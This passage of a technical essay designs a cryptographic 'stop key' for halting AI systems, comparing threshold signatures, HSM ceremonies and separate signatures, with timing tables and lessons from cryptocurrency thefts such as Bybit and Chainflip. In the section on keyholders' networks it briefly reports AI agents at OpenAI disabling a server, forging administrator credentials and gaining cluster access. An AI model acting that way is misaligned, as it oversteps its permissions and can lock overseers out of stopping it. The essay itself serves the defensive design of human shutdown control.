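| 09:08 to 09:41 UTC | Operators and users investigated, and one called for a global halt | People, in discussion |
| Soon afterwards | One operator paused trading for an hour, and others extended the pause | About 18 to 20 operators, each acting alone |
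| Block 26,183,438 | Trading halted across the network | Vote of operators |
| 5 seconds later | Signing halted | Vote of operators |
| 12 minutes 40 seconds after the trading halt | The network stopped monitoring other blockchains | Vote of operators |
| 34 minutes 15 seconds after the trading halt | The network stopped admitting and releasing operators | Vote of operators |
| 11:01 UTC | Developers made their first public statement | People |

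The last halt prevented the thief's computer from leaving with its bond. THORChain says in one place that the full halt took about an hour from the alert, and in another about two hours. The first vote took effect 34 minutes before the last, so it took effect about 26 or 86 minutes after the alert.

The operators needed only three people to agree, and none of them had to travel. THORChain set the number this low because waiting for a two-thirds majority would have made a rapid halt impossible. Its vaults used threshold signatures to move money, but the halts used votes, so this emergency is evidence about how quickly people coordinate online, not about threshold signing.

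Even the automatic checks came too late to save the money, but they were an improvement. THORChain's *Post-mortem* acknowledges that the only possible response to earlier thefts was for every operator to shut down their own machine.

### Two days to freeze stolen money

Arbitrum, a blockchain network, has a security council of 12 members, any nine of whom can change its core software immediately. Each member signs with a separate key, and the network counts the signatures. In April 2026, the council used this power to freeze about $71 million of the money stolen from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency platform.

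Arbitrum's Security Council froze the stolen ETH late on 20 April, between two and three days after the theft, which Kelp dated to 18 April in a post quoted by NewsBTC. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the time of the freeze as 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 21 April, but that date must be wrong, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. on the 21st.

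Arbitrum's notice does not include how long the council took to collect nine signatures. According to the notice, contributors first wrote software that temporarily gave the council power to move the thief's money, and the council checked it before signing. Griff Green, a council member, described "countless hours of debates", and Kelp said it had worked with council members for two days. Deciding on and preparing the order probably took most of the time, although one commenter on Arbitrum's forum asked the council to publish a full timeline so that others could judge.

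The council had to debate whether to seize property at all, and then invent a way to do it. An organisation with a stop key can decide in advance which incidents justify a stop, and keep unsigned templates that need only a target, a time and a few other fields. An unsigned template is no use to a thief, unlike an order that keyholders have already signed.

### An alarm at three in the morning

Suppose the alarm sounds at 3 a.m. where the HSM is, and the organisation has a 3-of-7 quorum. In the hardware design, keyholders carry their own cards and staff are always on site, so no safe is in the way. In the threshold design, keyholders carry laptops with their key shares. Every duration in this table is an assumption:

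| Keyholder | Situation | Answers the call after | Then needs this long to log in | Or this long to reach the HSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Awake at home, near the site | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2 | Asleep, an hour from the site | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| 3 | Asleep in another city | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| 4 | Asleep, with phone switched off | 4 hours | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
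| 5 | Awake in a hotel abroad | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 14 hours |
| 6 | On a long flight | 6 hours | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| 7 | Unreachable | Never | – | – |

The threshold group can use keyholders 1, 2 and 5. The hardware group needs keyholder 3 instead of 5, who is awake but 14 hours away. If staff call the keyholders only after the organisation has decided to stop the system, the stages take this long:

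| Stage | Threshold signature | HSM with cards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the alarm | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Assumed, using OpenAI's limit |
| Deciding | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Assumed |
| Reaching the slowest of the three | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | Assumed, from the table above |
| Logging in or travelling | 5 minutes | 3 hours | Assumed, from the table above |
| Reading and approving the command | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Assumed |
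| Unlocking the HSM and signing | 2 seconds | 10 minutes | Assumed, with the 2 seconds based on published tests |
| Delivering the command | 1 minute | 1 minute | Assumed |
| Checking that it worked | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Assumed |
| Total | 1 hour 16 minutes | 4 hours 26 minutes | Sum |

Calling all the keyholders as soon as the alarm sounds has no drawback except lost sleep. The threshold keyholders are then ready after 15 minutes and wait for the decision, so the total falls to 1 hour 1 minute. The hardware keyholders travel while staff confirm the alarm, and finish in 3 hours 41 minutes. If they needed two hours at the site before signing, as IANA does, instead of ten minutes, they would finish in 5 hours 31 minutes.

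Keyholder 3's journey accounts for nearly all of the difference, so the hardware group can remove most of that difference while keeping the HSM. If three keyholders were always on duty within 30 minutes of the site and answered within two minutes, they would arrive before the organisation had decided. The stop would then take 1 hour 11 minutes, ten minutes longer than with threshold signatures. Remote card readers would give the same result for keyholders 1, 2 and 5, provided keyholder 5 had brought one. A rota of people who live near each other is easier to arrange, but a local disaster or a kidnapper could disrupt it more easily.

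The quorum can affect the time to a signed stop more than the design does. Under a 5-of-7 rule, the threshold group would have to wait for keyholder 4 to switch on the phone, so the stop would take 4 hours 21 minutes. That is longer than the 3-of-7 hardware group needs, even including keyholder 3's journey.

### When the keyholders' network is down

All these times assume that phones and the internet work. THORChain's operators coordinated their halt on Discord, an outside chat service where the presumed thief also had an account. At OpenAI, the agents knocked out an internal server, later forged administrator credentials for its replacement, and by 19 July had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. If keyholders had to log in through a network compromised like this, the system they wanted to stop might be able to lock them out. They need a connection that doesn't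 depend on the organisation's servers or accounts.

If the internet fails but phones still work, a FROST group using Ed25519 could sign by reading numbers aloud. Each keyholder's two commitments take up 64 bytes, and each signature share takes up 32. Written with two characters per byte, they come to 128 and 64 characters. On a conference call, three keyholders would have to read out

3 × 128 + 3 × 64 = 576 characters

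or about ten minutes' worth at an assumed one character per second. All three would also need the same command on their computers, which they could build from a template and check by comparing its hash. Eavesdroppers would learn nothing secret. A misheard character would spoil the signature, and the group would have to start again with new nonces. The software would need a way to type the numbers in, which the organisation should test beforehand.

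Threshold ECDSA with Paillier encryption is impractical to run by phone. Three signers need 12 conversions, each with a reply containing a ciphertext of about 512 bytes. Reading the replies aloud would take nearly three and a half hours, not counting the zero-knowledge proofs that keep the key safe.

If phones fail as well, the hardware design has an advantage because an offline HSM can sign without a network. But someone still has to tell the keyholders to come. They could agree beforehand to go to the site whenever they lose contact for an hour, although anyone asleep would not notice. Threshold keyholders could follow the same rule, bring their laptops to an agreed place and connect them with a cable. They could meet in almost any building, whereas the hardware keyholders need one with a working HSM.

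Neither design helps if the receivers are cut off. Even in IANA's disaster plans, staff have to send the finished signatures to Verisign. Someone could carry a stop command to a data centre on a memory stick, but a large AI system may run in several data centres, and the organisation may not know where all its copies are. Expiring licences would still halt chips that can't receive messages, but not at once. If each chip has a one-week licence and renews it only when it runs out, a chip will keep running for three and a half days on average after the network fails, and some will run for almost seven. Daily licences would reduce the average to 12 hours, but an ordinary network failure lasting a day would then halt every chip it cut off.

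## Proving who signed and what they were shown

After a stop, the owner of the halted machines will want to know whether the order was genuine. An auditor has four questions to answer:

1. Is the signature valid?
2. Which keyholders took part?
3. What did they believe they were signing?
4. Has anyone used the key at another time?

Anyone with the public key can check the signature in milliseconds. Everything else requires evidence from outside the signature.

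### What ceremony records prove

IANA publishes an unusually full record of its ceremonies. For the ceremony on 25 April 2024, *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) lists footage from three cameras, the script with notes made on the day, logs from the HSM and the signing computer, and that computer's operating-system images. An auditor from another company and a representative of Verisign attend, and members of the public can apply to watch.

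| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated script | Which steps staff took, and where they departed from the plan | Anything the witness didn't notice |
| Video | Who was in the room and what they handled | What happened inside the HSM or out of view |
| Outside witnesses | That people with other employers saw the same events | What the machines did with the data |
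| Bag numbers | That the bag is the one staff sealed last time | That nobody tampered with the contents before that |
| HSM and computer logs | Which commands the equipment recorded, and when | Use of the same key in another device |
| Software image and its hash | What program the computer was meant to run | That it ran that program, unless witnesses checked the hash in the room |
| Outside audit | That staff followed their procedures in the period the auditor examined | That the procedures were good enough |

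The records are most useful together. In April 2024 the HSM's log began at 18:23 UTC and the signing log at 18:36, so anyone can check the video at those times to see who was at the table. To fake a ceremony, staff would have to make the footage, logs and script match one another and what several outsiders remember.

None of this rules out a hidden copy of the key. An auditor can check that every backup listed in the HSM's log is in its safe. But if someone altered the HSM's firmware before the key was generated, the device could have made another copy without logging it. A thief could also have calculated the private key from the public key, as the ROCA flaw allowed. Anyone with such a copy could then sign on a different machine, out of view of the cameras.

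The counter in each stop command provides a simple but partial check for a copied key. If the last order from a ceremony was number 27 and a chip receives number 28, someone has used the key elsewhere. But the organisation can detect the copy this way only once the thief uses it.

### A signature without names

An HSM's signature doesn't show whose cards unlocked it, so the auditor relies on the ceremony's records. A threshold signature doesn't identify its makers either, and there may be no ceremony to consult. In the FROST example, keyholders 1 and 3 produced the signature R = 9 and z = 7. Other people could have produced exactly the same one:

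| Who signs | Nonces, after applying the binding factors | Signature shares | R | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders 1 and 3 | 6 and 10 | 4 and 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Keyholders 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 9 | 7 |
| A thief with the whole key | 5 | None | 9 | 7 |

The signature depends only on the private key and the sum of the nonces, which is 5 (mod 11) in every row. With 256-bit numbers, nobody would get the same signature twice, but every quorum would still be equally likely to produce any given signature.

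An organisation that wants to know who signed must therefore keep a transcript containing the command, the list of commitments and each signature share. The signature shares alone are poor evidence, even though anyone can check them against the public counterparts of the keyholders' key shares. Keyholders 1 and 3 can use their key shares, 10 and 5, to work out the whole line, 7 + 3x, and from it keyholder 2's key share, which is 2. They could then fabricate a session in which keyholder 2 took part. Any M keyholders who pool their key shares can frame anyone else in the group this way.

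To prevent this, each keyholder should sign their messages with a personal key unrelated to the stop key. Several parties should keep copies of the transcript, since those who made an improper order would want to get rid of it. The group should also avoid one published speedup for FROST. Connolly and colleagues advise against it because it removes the guarantee that the keyholders who began a session are the ones who finished it.

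Personal signatures also help when signing fails. A protocol has identifiable abort if the group can tell whose bad message made a signing session fail. FROST has this property for wrong signature shares, but only if the group can be sure who sent each message. Without a personal signature on the share, a dishonest coordinator could alter it and blame the sender. Identifiable abort doesn't show who took part in producing a valid signature.

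### Schemes that identify the signers

An accountable-subgroup signature lets any subset of a group sign together and shows which members signed. In a typical design, each keyholder has their own key. The receiver combines the named signers' public keys, checks the signature against the combined key, and counts the names to see whether they make a quorum. One quorum can't forge another's signature, because keyholders can't calculate each other's private keys.

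That openness has drawbacks. The signature tells an attacker how many keyholders to compromise and which ones are currently active. It also tells the angry owner of a halted data centre whom to blame. In 2022, Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, proposed a compromise in which only the holder of a secret tracing key can identify the signers. In outline, it works like this:

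1. A quorum makes an accountable signature, which identifies its members.
2. The coordinator encrypts that signature so that only the tracing key can decrypt it.
3. The coordinator attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted signature is valid.

Receivers check the proof and learn that a quorum signed, but not who was in it or how large it had to be.

| Scheme | What a receiver learns | Who can identify the signers |
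|---|---|---|
| FROST | The group's key made the signature | Anyone with a reliable transcript |
| Accountable-subgroup signature | The name of every signer | Everyone |
| Private accountability | Enough keyholders signed | The coordinator and the tracing-key holder |

Tracing shows which keys signed, but not who used them. If thieves sign with keys stolen from three keyholders, the trace leads to those keyholders, who may be innocent. The trace is still useful because the organisation learns which machines to examine. A FROST signature made with stolen shares does not show whose shares were used.

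Boneh and Komlo's signatures are larger and need an unusual check that ordinary receivers couldn't perform. In the simpler of the scheme's two practical versions, a signature for seven keyholders contains 11 curve points and 19 numbers. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes, fifteen times the size of a FROST signature.

The tracing key also needs a trustworthy holder, because whoever holds it can unmask signers at will. Boneh and Komlo suggest sharing it among several parties. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* that the scheme relies on an honest coordinator and an honest tracer, and they distribute both jobs. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds witnesses to the tracing. For a group of seven known keyholders, FROST with personally signed transcripts is simpler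 and probably sufficient, as long as an outsider keeps a copy of the transcripts.

### A public log, and signatures that nobody requested

Transcripts cover only the sessions the group knows about. To find other uses of the key, the organisation can publish everything it signs in an append-only log, where people can add entries but not remove them. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who saved the latest hash can detect the change. Independent observers should compare their saved hashes, in case the log's operator shows different versions to different people.

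Receivers report the signatures they accept. If a chip accepts an order that isn't in the log, someone has used the key outside the agreed process.

Receivers could also reject any signature that comes without proof that it is in the log. If the log arranges its hashes as a tree, the proof for an entry in a log of a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Requiring this proof suits permissions that expire, because a thief could no longer keep a system running in secret, and if the log failed, the system would at worst halt. It doesn't suit stop commands, because anyone who knocked the log offline could block a stop. Receivers of stop commands should therefore halt first and report afterwards.

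The theft from Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange network, shows why people need to watch a log. The computers that run the network, called validators, hold shares of its vault keys. On 20 November 2026 an attacker registered as a new validator, which was enough for existing validators to accept its connections. According to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker then appears to have exploited a flaw in networking software, run code on validators' machines and copied their key shares. The next morning the attacker used the shares to take about $12.6 million.

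The signatures were valid, but Chainflip's network had never requested them. Thieves who have M shares can rebuild the key or run the signing protocol on their own machines. They can do this without contacting the coordinator or the honest keyholders, who therefore have no session to record and can't use identifiable abort to identify anyone.

Blockchains are public logs, and Chainflip had a monitor that issued a warning eight minutes after the first theft. But staff were still evaluating the monitor, which had produced false alarms, and they had not connected it to their paging system. The thief emptied a second vault 22 minutes after the warning, and a person raised the alarm half an hour after that. Chainflip then replaced its keys, but Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* reports that three hours later the thief used the old key to take another 10.5 bitcoin.

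### How Bybit's executives signed away $1.5 billion

In the Bybit theft of February 2025, the authorized signers used their own keys, and nobody had copied a key. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept customers' ether in a wallet that required signatures from at least three separate keys. Every two or three weeks, staff moved some of the ether to the account from which Bybit paid withdrawals. They prepared these transfers on a website run by another company, Safe, and approved them on hardware devices that held their keys.

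The attackers first infected a Safe developer's laptop and used its active login tokens to get past multi-factor authentication, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. On 19 February at 15:29 UTC, they altered a script on Safe's website. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that the new code acted only on Bybit's wallet and one other address, which investigators couldn't identify.

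Bybit began a routine transfer almost 47 hours later. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the script did each time someone signed:

1. It saved a copy of the intended transfer.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
3. After the signer approved, it took the resulting signature and attached it to the saved copy.
4. It passed this mismatched pair to Safe's server, which apparently accepted it and showed the next signer the intended transfer.

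The substituted transaction called a function named "transfer", for an amount of zero. The function belonged to a program the attackers had written, and the transaction made Bybit's wallet run that program with the wallet's own authority. The program overwrote the setting that specified where the wallet's rules were stored. From then on, the wallet used rules set by the attackers, who could take everything in it.

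Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign, at home in Singapore. Zhou checked that the web address was Safe's. The Ledger device displayed a block of code instead of a destination, and Zhou later admitted to not having checked it completely, according to CriptoNoticias. Half an hour after Zhou signed, Bybit's chief financial officer phoned to say that all the ether was gone, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times story carried in the Oman Observer. The attackers had taken more than 401,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

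Reading the transaction more carefully might not have saved the money. The clearest warning was a field that had changed from 0 to 1, which meant the wallet would run another program's code as its own, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type on 14 January. Investigators found no break-in at Bybit itself, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. An audit of only the signatures and signers would have found nothing wrong.

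The same deception could work against either design for a stop key. In a card ceremony, the keyholders unlock the HSM and then watch one computer's screen while it sends the command, so an attacker who controls that computer can deceive all of them at once. FROST keyholders each have their own screen, and if one machine receives a different command, the signature shares don't combine into a valid signature. An attacker therefore has to make the same change to what M machines sign. This happened at Bybit, where one altered website reached every signer, so separate screens help only if the software behind them comes from separate sources.

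### Making sure keyholders see what they sign

The most important defence is an independent display. Each keyholder needs a device that receives the command, shows its contents on its own screen, and signs only what it has shown. In the FROST design, the device would hold the key share. In the hardware design, the HSM could show the command on a built-in screen, or each keyholder could check the finished order on their own device before anyone releases it. (The HSM must then be unable to send the order out by itself.)

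A display is useful only if people can understand it. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a wallet with only the few functions it needed, because its devices could then have described every transaction in plain words. A stop key has an easier job than a general-purpose wallet. Its commands can follow one short template:

> STOP cluster 14, including copies and sub-agents. Order 28. Signed 5 December 2026, 14:05 UTC. Expires 15:05 UTC.

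Receivers should reject anything that doesn't fit the template, so that nobody can hide a change of firmware or public key inside a stop command. The list of chips behind each name also needs protection, because an attacker who adds chips to the list for cluster 14 can turn a small stop into a large one without changing the text on the screen.

The software should also check each signature against the displayed command. Safe has since added such a check to its server. If the second signer's computer had run this check, the first signature would have failed it, exposing the fraud before the wallet had enough signatures to act.

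Finally, keyholders should confirm the order through a second channel, ideally by phoning the person who made the decision on a number they already have. Phoning each other isn't enough, because they may all have been shown the same false page. Bybit's signers needed to compare what their devices were about to sign, since they could have compared their web pages and found them identical.

Keyholders can prove which command they were shown by reading out its hash, provided an independent device calculates it. They should read all 64 characters, which takes about a minute. If they read only the first eight, an attacker who can calculate a trillion hashes a second needs about four thousandths of a second to find a forged command whose hash starts with the same eight.

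Independent devices can have flaws too. In October 2026, White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* described thefts from more than 300 devices, many apparently bought from one reseller. Researchers who opened some of the devices found an added chip and antenna that captured the owner's secrets and sent them over the mobile network. An organisation should buy its devices directly from more than one manufacturer and open a few at random.

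### Impersonation and coercion

Remote keyholders have to decide whether a voice on the phone belongs to the duty officer. An impostor with a cloned voice can call each of them, describe a convincing emergency and ask them to sign. Keyholders who meet in person can recognise each other and ask questions, although an impostor could still have arranged the meeting.

Remote workers are also easier to reach with malware. According to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, the attackers who stole $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026 had posed as recruiters the month before and sent an engineer a coding assignment containing malware. From the engineer's machine, they reached a credential that let them submit transactions. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) notes that they didn't steal Binance's keys, because its systems signed whatever the attackers wrote. Those systems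 paid withdrawals without a person's approval, and a stop key should never work that way.

The remote design resists coercion better. To force a 3-of-7 group to sign, a gang would have to hold three people in different cities before the order expired, without any of them raising the alarm. At a ceremony, the gang would find a whole quorum in one building. IANA's public page for its April 2024 ceremony gave the town and starting time. An emergency ceremony wouldn't be advertised, but an attacker who set off a false alarm would know where the keyholders were going. The building can have guards and cameras, which a keyholder's home usually lacks, but meeting there also puts the whole quorum under the jurisdiction of one police force and one court.

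A duress code, a second PIN that a threatened keyholder can enter, helps in both designs. With FROST, however, if the code makes the device send a wrong signature share, the session fails and identifiable abort shows the coordinator who caused it. A kidnapper watching the coordinator's screen would see this too. Having the code silently alert the other keyholders is safer, because they can then refuse to sign and blame the network for the failure.

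Deception is probably a greater danger than force for most organisations, because attackers can attempt it from another country as often as they like. Deception alone was enough at Bybit, Drift and Binance. Gathering keyholders in one room protects them from an impostor on the phone, but not from a screen that shows false information, and it makes force easier. A remote group with independent displays and a strict call-back rule gets most of the protection of a meeting without revealing where to find the quorum.

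## Combining the designs and testing the result

Each keyholder can sign the stop command with their own ordinary private key instead of sharing one key, and the receiver can count the signatures. A group can also combine the two designs, either by keeping threshold shares inside smartcards or by signing stop orders at a ceremony and storing them for an emergency.

### Separate signatures

Arbitrum's council uses separate signatures, a method also called multisignature. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, uses the same method for a purpose closer to a stop key's. It assigns each task, such as approving a release, to a role with several public keys and a quorum. The most powerful role, the root, signs the list of keys for every role, including its own.

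Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, protects its keys this way. Its root has five keyholders, any three of whom can sign. Each keeps a key on a YubiKey, a small hardware token. They created the first keys on a live stream in 2021. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* explains that the project chose keyholders from different companies and regions.

Sigstore asks its keyholders to take part remotely in two or three scheduled signings a year, plus any unexpected ones. Each keyholder reads the proposed change online, checks that it makes sense, signs it with a token and uploads the signature. Keyholders going on a long trip must take their token or warn the others.

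This is much simpler than a threshold protocol, because signatures can arrive in any order and nobody has to exchange nonce commitments first. Malware on one laptop can misuse that keyholder's key but can't extract anyone else's, whereas a faulty threshold ECDSA program could let it do so. The group can use ML-DSA with any quorum, without the experimental protocols. The signers are also visible, because each signature comes with the identifier of the key that made it, and Sigstore's *root signing* page matches identifiers to names.

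The cost falls on the receivers, which in a 3-of-7 group have to store seven public keys and check three signatures:

| | One shared key | Separate keys, 3-of-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 public keys | 32 bytes | 224 bytes |
| Ed25519 signatures | 64 bytes | 192 bytes |
| ML-DSA public keys (smallest version) | 1,312 bytes | 9,184 bytes |
| ML-DSA signatures (smallest version) | 2,420 bytes | 7,260 bytes |

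The difference would hardly matter on a server, but Petrie's design would need room for the extra keys and checks in each of its thousands of blocks. The receiver must also check that the signatures come from three different keys, or one keyholder could sign three times.

Replacing a keyholder changes the list of keys, so every receiver needs an update, which chips with fixed keys can't accept. Under the rule in FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, which describes one use of The Update Framework, a receiver accepts a new list only if quorums from both the old list and the new one have signed it. If a 3-of-5 group of A, B, C, D and E replaces E with F, signatures from A, B and C satisfy both conditions. A receiver that has missed several changes goes through them one at a time, so the organisation must keep every old list.

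A machine's owner could also withhold the new list, so that the machine still trusts a keyholder the group has dismissed. The framework defends against this by making signed files expire and having a server re-sign them regularly. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this the most controversial part of the framework. Receivers of stop commands should probably keep using an expired list, because otherwise anyone who cut off the updates could block a stop.

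Even this scheme can fail because of software faults. *Rewriting root signing* (Kukkonen, 2024) reports that Sigstore rewrote its signing tools after several incompatibility incidents. With a stop key, a similar fault might make receivers reject an order that every keyholder had signed correctly.

### Threshold shares inside smartcards

A key share on a laptop is exposed to malware. If a smartcard holds the share and does the keyholder's part of the calculation itself, the share never leaves tamper-resistant hardware, and the whole key still never exists in one place.

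Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built an HSM called Myst from 120 smartcards. They were worried about chips rather than people, because someone at a factory could plant a back door that no test would find. In Myst, cards from different makers hold the shares, and the key stays secret if at least one card in a group is honest. If a group has three cards from different makers, each with an independent 5% chance of a back door, the chance that all three have one is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

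Smartcards can run standard algorithms quickly, but most don't let programmers multiply two large numbers directly. Myst's cards use their RSA circuits to square numbers instead, and rely on the identity

ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

For example, 3 × 5 is (64 − 9 − 25)/2, or 15. Signing took about 517 milliseconds for every group size tested, up to ten cards, because the cards work in parallel. Forty groups of three produced 77 signatures a second. That rate would be enough for the one or two licences a second in Petrie's firmware design, but not for the 23,000 a second in the circuit-level design.

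Those times exclude the time the cards spent preparing nonces in advance. Dufka, Sedlacek and Svenda report in *SHINE* that this advance preparation was vulnerable to the many-session forgery attack described by Drijvers and colleagues. They designed a replacement that runs on smartcards, but it requires every member of the group to sign.

Dufka and Švenda (2023), in *Enabling Efficient Threshold Signature Computation via Java Card API*, then put FROST itself on ordinary programmable smartcards. Their program, *JCFROST*, was the first open smartcard program for a threshold protocol that supported any quorum. Dufka (2023) reports in *A Threshold Signature Protocol Implementation via JavaCard API* that signing on a card from 2020 took less than two seconds for quorums of up to four, and that the time grew steadily with larger quorums. *JCFROST* is mainly a demonstration. Its running time can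 reveal secrets to an attacker who measures it precisely, so its documentation recommends it only as an additional layer of protection.

In 2023, Dufka thought threshold ECDSA was too complex for this approach. In *Two-party ECDSA with JavaCard-based smartcards* (2025), Dufka, Laud and Švenda had a card and a computer sign together using the Lindell17 protocol. The card needed 5.9 seconds to sign, or 0.2 seconds with a presignature. Malware on the computer could use the Broken Record attack to extract the card's key share in about 25 minutes, unless the card stopped after a failed signature.

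Other hardware is faster. CSEM, a Swiss research centre, found that FROST on a small embedded chip takes 0.036 + 0.11M seconds for a quorum of M, or 0.37 seconds for a quorum of three. *Threshold signatures on smartcards* (Dufka, 2025) presents a demonstration platform that connects cards, phones and computers in M-of-N groups. Speed is therefore no longer the obstacle, but a stop key would need audited code that runs in constant time and an independent display, which a bare card lacks.

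An organisation could keep its share in an HSM instead, provided the HSM can run the protocol internally. If the HSM only stores the share and sends it to a computer for signing, malware on that computer can copy it.

### Stop orders signed in advance

A hardware group can also respond quickly if it signs stop orders in advance. At a ceremony, the HSM signs an order for each cluster. The group then stores the orders where a few people can release them in an emergency without having to reach the HSM.

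Ethereum, a large blockchain network, provides a working example. Its validators are computers that help run the network, each backed by a deposit. The deposit's owner often hires someone else to operate the validator. Originally, only the operator's key could sign an exit, the order that retires a validator and lets the owner recover the deposit. An operator who refused to sign could prevent the owner from recovering it, so some owners obtained signed exits in advance.

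Lido, which pools deposits and distributes them among many operators, instead has the operators store their own signed exits. A program submits one whenever Lido asks. Lido's *Withdrawals* explains that Lido didn't want to hold the exits itself, because one software error or break-in could then have retired every operator's validators. It suggested signing exits for only about 10% of validators at a time. Lido has no simple way to check that the stored exits exist, so it monitors whether validators exit on request.

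Stored orders create three risks that a stored key doesn't:

- A thief doesn't have to sign anything. Lido's *General Information* warns that someone who gets hold of signed exits can simply submit them, and recommends encryption.
- An order can go stale. Exits used to lapse after two network upgrades. Lion (2023), in *EIP-7044*, proposed the change that made them permanent, but it also invalidated exits that people had already signed for the upgrade called Deneb.
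- An order can work somewhere its signers didn't intend. If Ethereum split into two networks, the same exit would retire a validator on both. Lion's change removed the protection against this, on the grounds that no money was at risk.

A stored stop order could similarly become useless after a firmware update, or halt a new cluster that had inherited an old one's name.

Ethereum has since given owners a more direct method, which lets them order an exit with their own key. *EIP-7002* (Ryan, Kalinin and colleagues, 2023), which specifies this method, calls pre-signed exits an insufficient workaround. Figment, which operates validators, recommends the new method in *Exiting ETH validator* but still supplies pre-signed exits.

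The group that controls a stop key could limit the risks by holding a quarterly ceremony to sign 13 orders for each cluster, with each order valid for one week. It could encrypt each order with a different secret and split that secret among seven keyholders, any three of whom could rebuild it. Secret sharing works here because a rebuilt secret decrypts only one order and can't sign another. But any three keyholders could then cause a stop, even if the HSM requires a larger quorum.

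Stored orders also need their own counter. Otherwise, the next ordinary order would carry a higher number, and receivers would reject every stored order. With a separate counter, the group can cancel stolen orders by signing one cancellation with a higher number, as long as it reaches the receivers before the thief's order does. A cluster built after the ceremony has no stored orders until the next ceremony.

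### A remote pause and an in-person restart

Pausing a system by mistake usually does less harm than restarting a dangerous one, so an order to pause can require a smaller quorum than an order to restart. THORChain already distinguishes an hour's pause, which any operator can order, from a longer halt. The arrangement below is an illustration that nobody has built. It has seven keyholders from seven organisations, and receivers whose software the company can update.

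| Order | Who must agree | How they sign | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any 3 of 7, remotely | FROST | 72 hours, renewable once in 30 days |
| Extend a pause, halt indefinitely or restart | Any 5 of 7, in person | Cards that unlock an HSM at either of two sites | None |
| Replace any key | Any 5 of 7, in person | Separate signatures with personal keys | None |

A pause ends by itself unless the in-person quorum extends it. With one renewal it lasts six days, long enough to hold a ceremony even after a four-day delay like the one a jammed safe caused IANA. Each receiver enforces the limits and stores nine public keys (one for pauses, one for the HSM and seven personal ones), which take up 288 bytes. The personal keys are on cards from three makers, none of which supplies more than three cards. Receivers can't check whether people met to replace a key, so the group itself has to enforce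 the rule that they meet.

#### Two corrupt keyholders

Two corrupt keyholders can't order a pause or a restart, and they can't block a pause, because the other five can still order one. But all five must then attend to extend the pause. If one is ill, the system resumes after six days. A 4-of-7 rule would tolerate that absence, but would reduce the number of corrupt keyholders needed to restart the system from five to four.

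If the two deceive a third, they can pause the system for six days in every 30. They can also use up both pauses before they do something dangerous, leaving the others unable to pause remotely for the next 24 days. The in-person quorum should therefore be able to reset the limit.

#### An unreachable majority

If four keyholders are unreachable, the other three can pause the system and renew the pause. If at least two more don't then appear within six days, the system resumes, whether or not it is safe. An organisation that fears its AI more than an outage could make pauses last until a restart, but three corrupt keyholders could then keep the system off until five people gathered to restart it.

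#### A flaw in the signing software

Suppose researchers find that the FROST software leaks its key. A thief could cause six days of pauses a month, but couldn't restart anything. Five keyholders would meet to install a new pause key, and could use the HSM for any stop in the meantime. A flaw in the HSM is more serious, because a thief might restart a halted system. The group can replace that key too, since replacement orders don't depend on the HSM. A flaw in one maker's cards exposes at most three personal keys, two fewer than a forger needs.

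None of this helps if the flaw is in the receivers' checking code, or if a machine's owner blocks the replacement order.

#### A destroyed site

If fire destroys one site, keyholders take their cards to the other, which has a copy of the HSM's key. Remote pauses work without either site. If both sites are lost, five personal signatures can install a new key. The group should also replace the key if it can't find the burned HSM. CCAT's *Certificate authority ceremonies*, a telescope project's guide to managing its own keys, tells staff to treat an HSM as compromised if it leaves its safe under uncontrolled conditions.

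### The case for one simple design

The example design handles all four cases reasonably well, but it needs three signing systems, and keyholders and engineers have to audit, update and practise using each one. If each system has an independent 2% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Receivers also have to count pauses and keep time correctly, which adds code where mistakes are hardest to repair. Keyholders who sign only a few times a year may forget which procedure applies.

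A company with one data centre and servers it can update might do better with separate signatures for every order, using a 3-of-5 quorum and hardware tokens like Sigstore's. The same quorum would authorise both pausing and restarting, so three keyholders could restart a dangerous system, but staff could understand the whole arrangement and test it in a morning. The more elaborate version makes sense only if the organisation has enough people to run it and would suffer much more from a wrongful restart than from a wrongful pause.

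### Checking that an installed system works

A drill should use the real stop key to halt a machine that exists only for testing. Sigstore's *root-signing-staging* provides a separate test version of its root. This is useful for trying new software but can't show that the real keys work. Test settings can also cause failures. Lido's *Validator Ejector Guide* describes a trial mode that sends no exits and warns operators to turn it off in normal use. If an operator forgot, the program would appear to be running but never retire a validator. A drill that ends with a halted machine would expose this kind of mistake.

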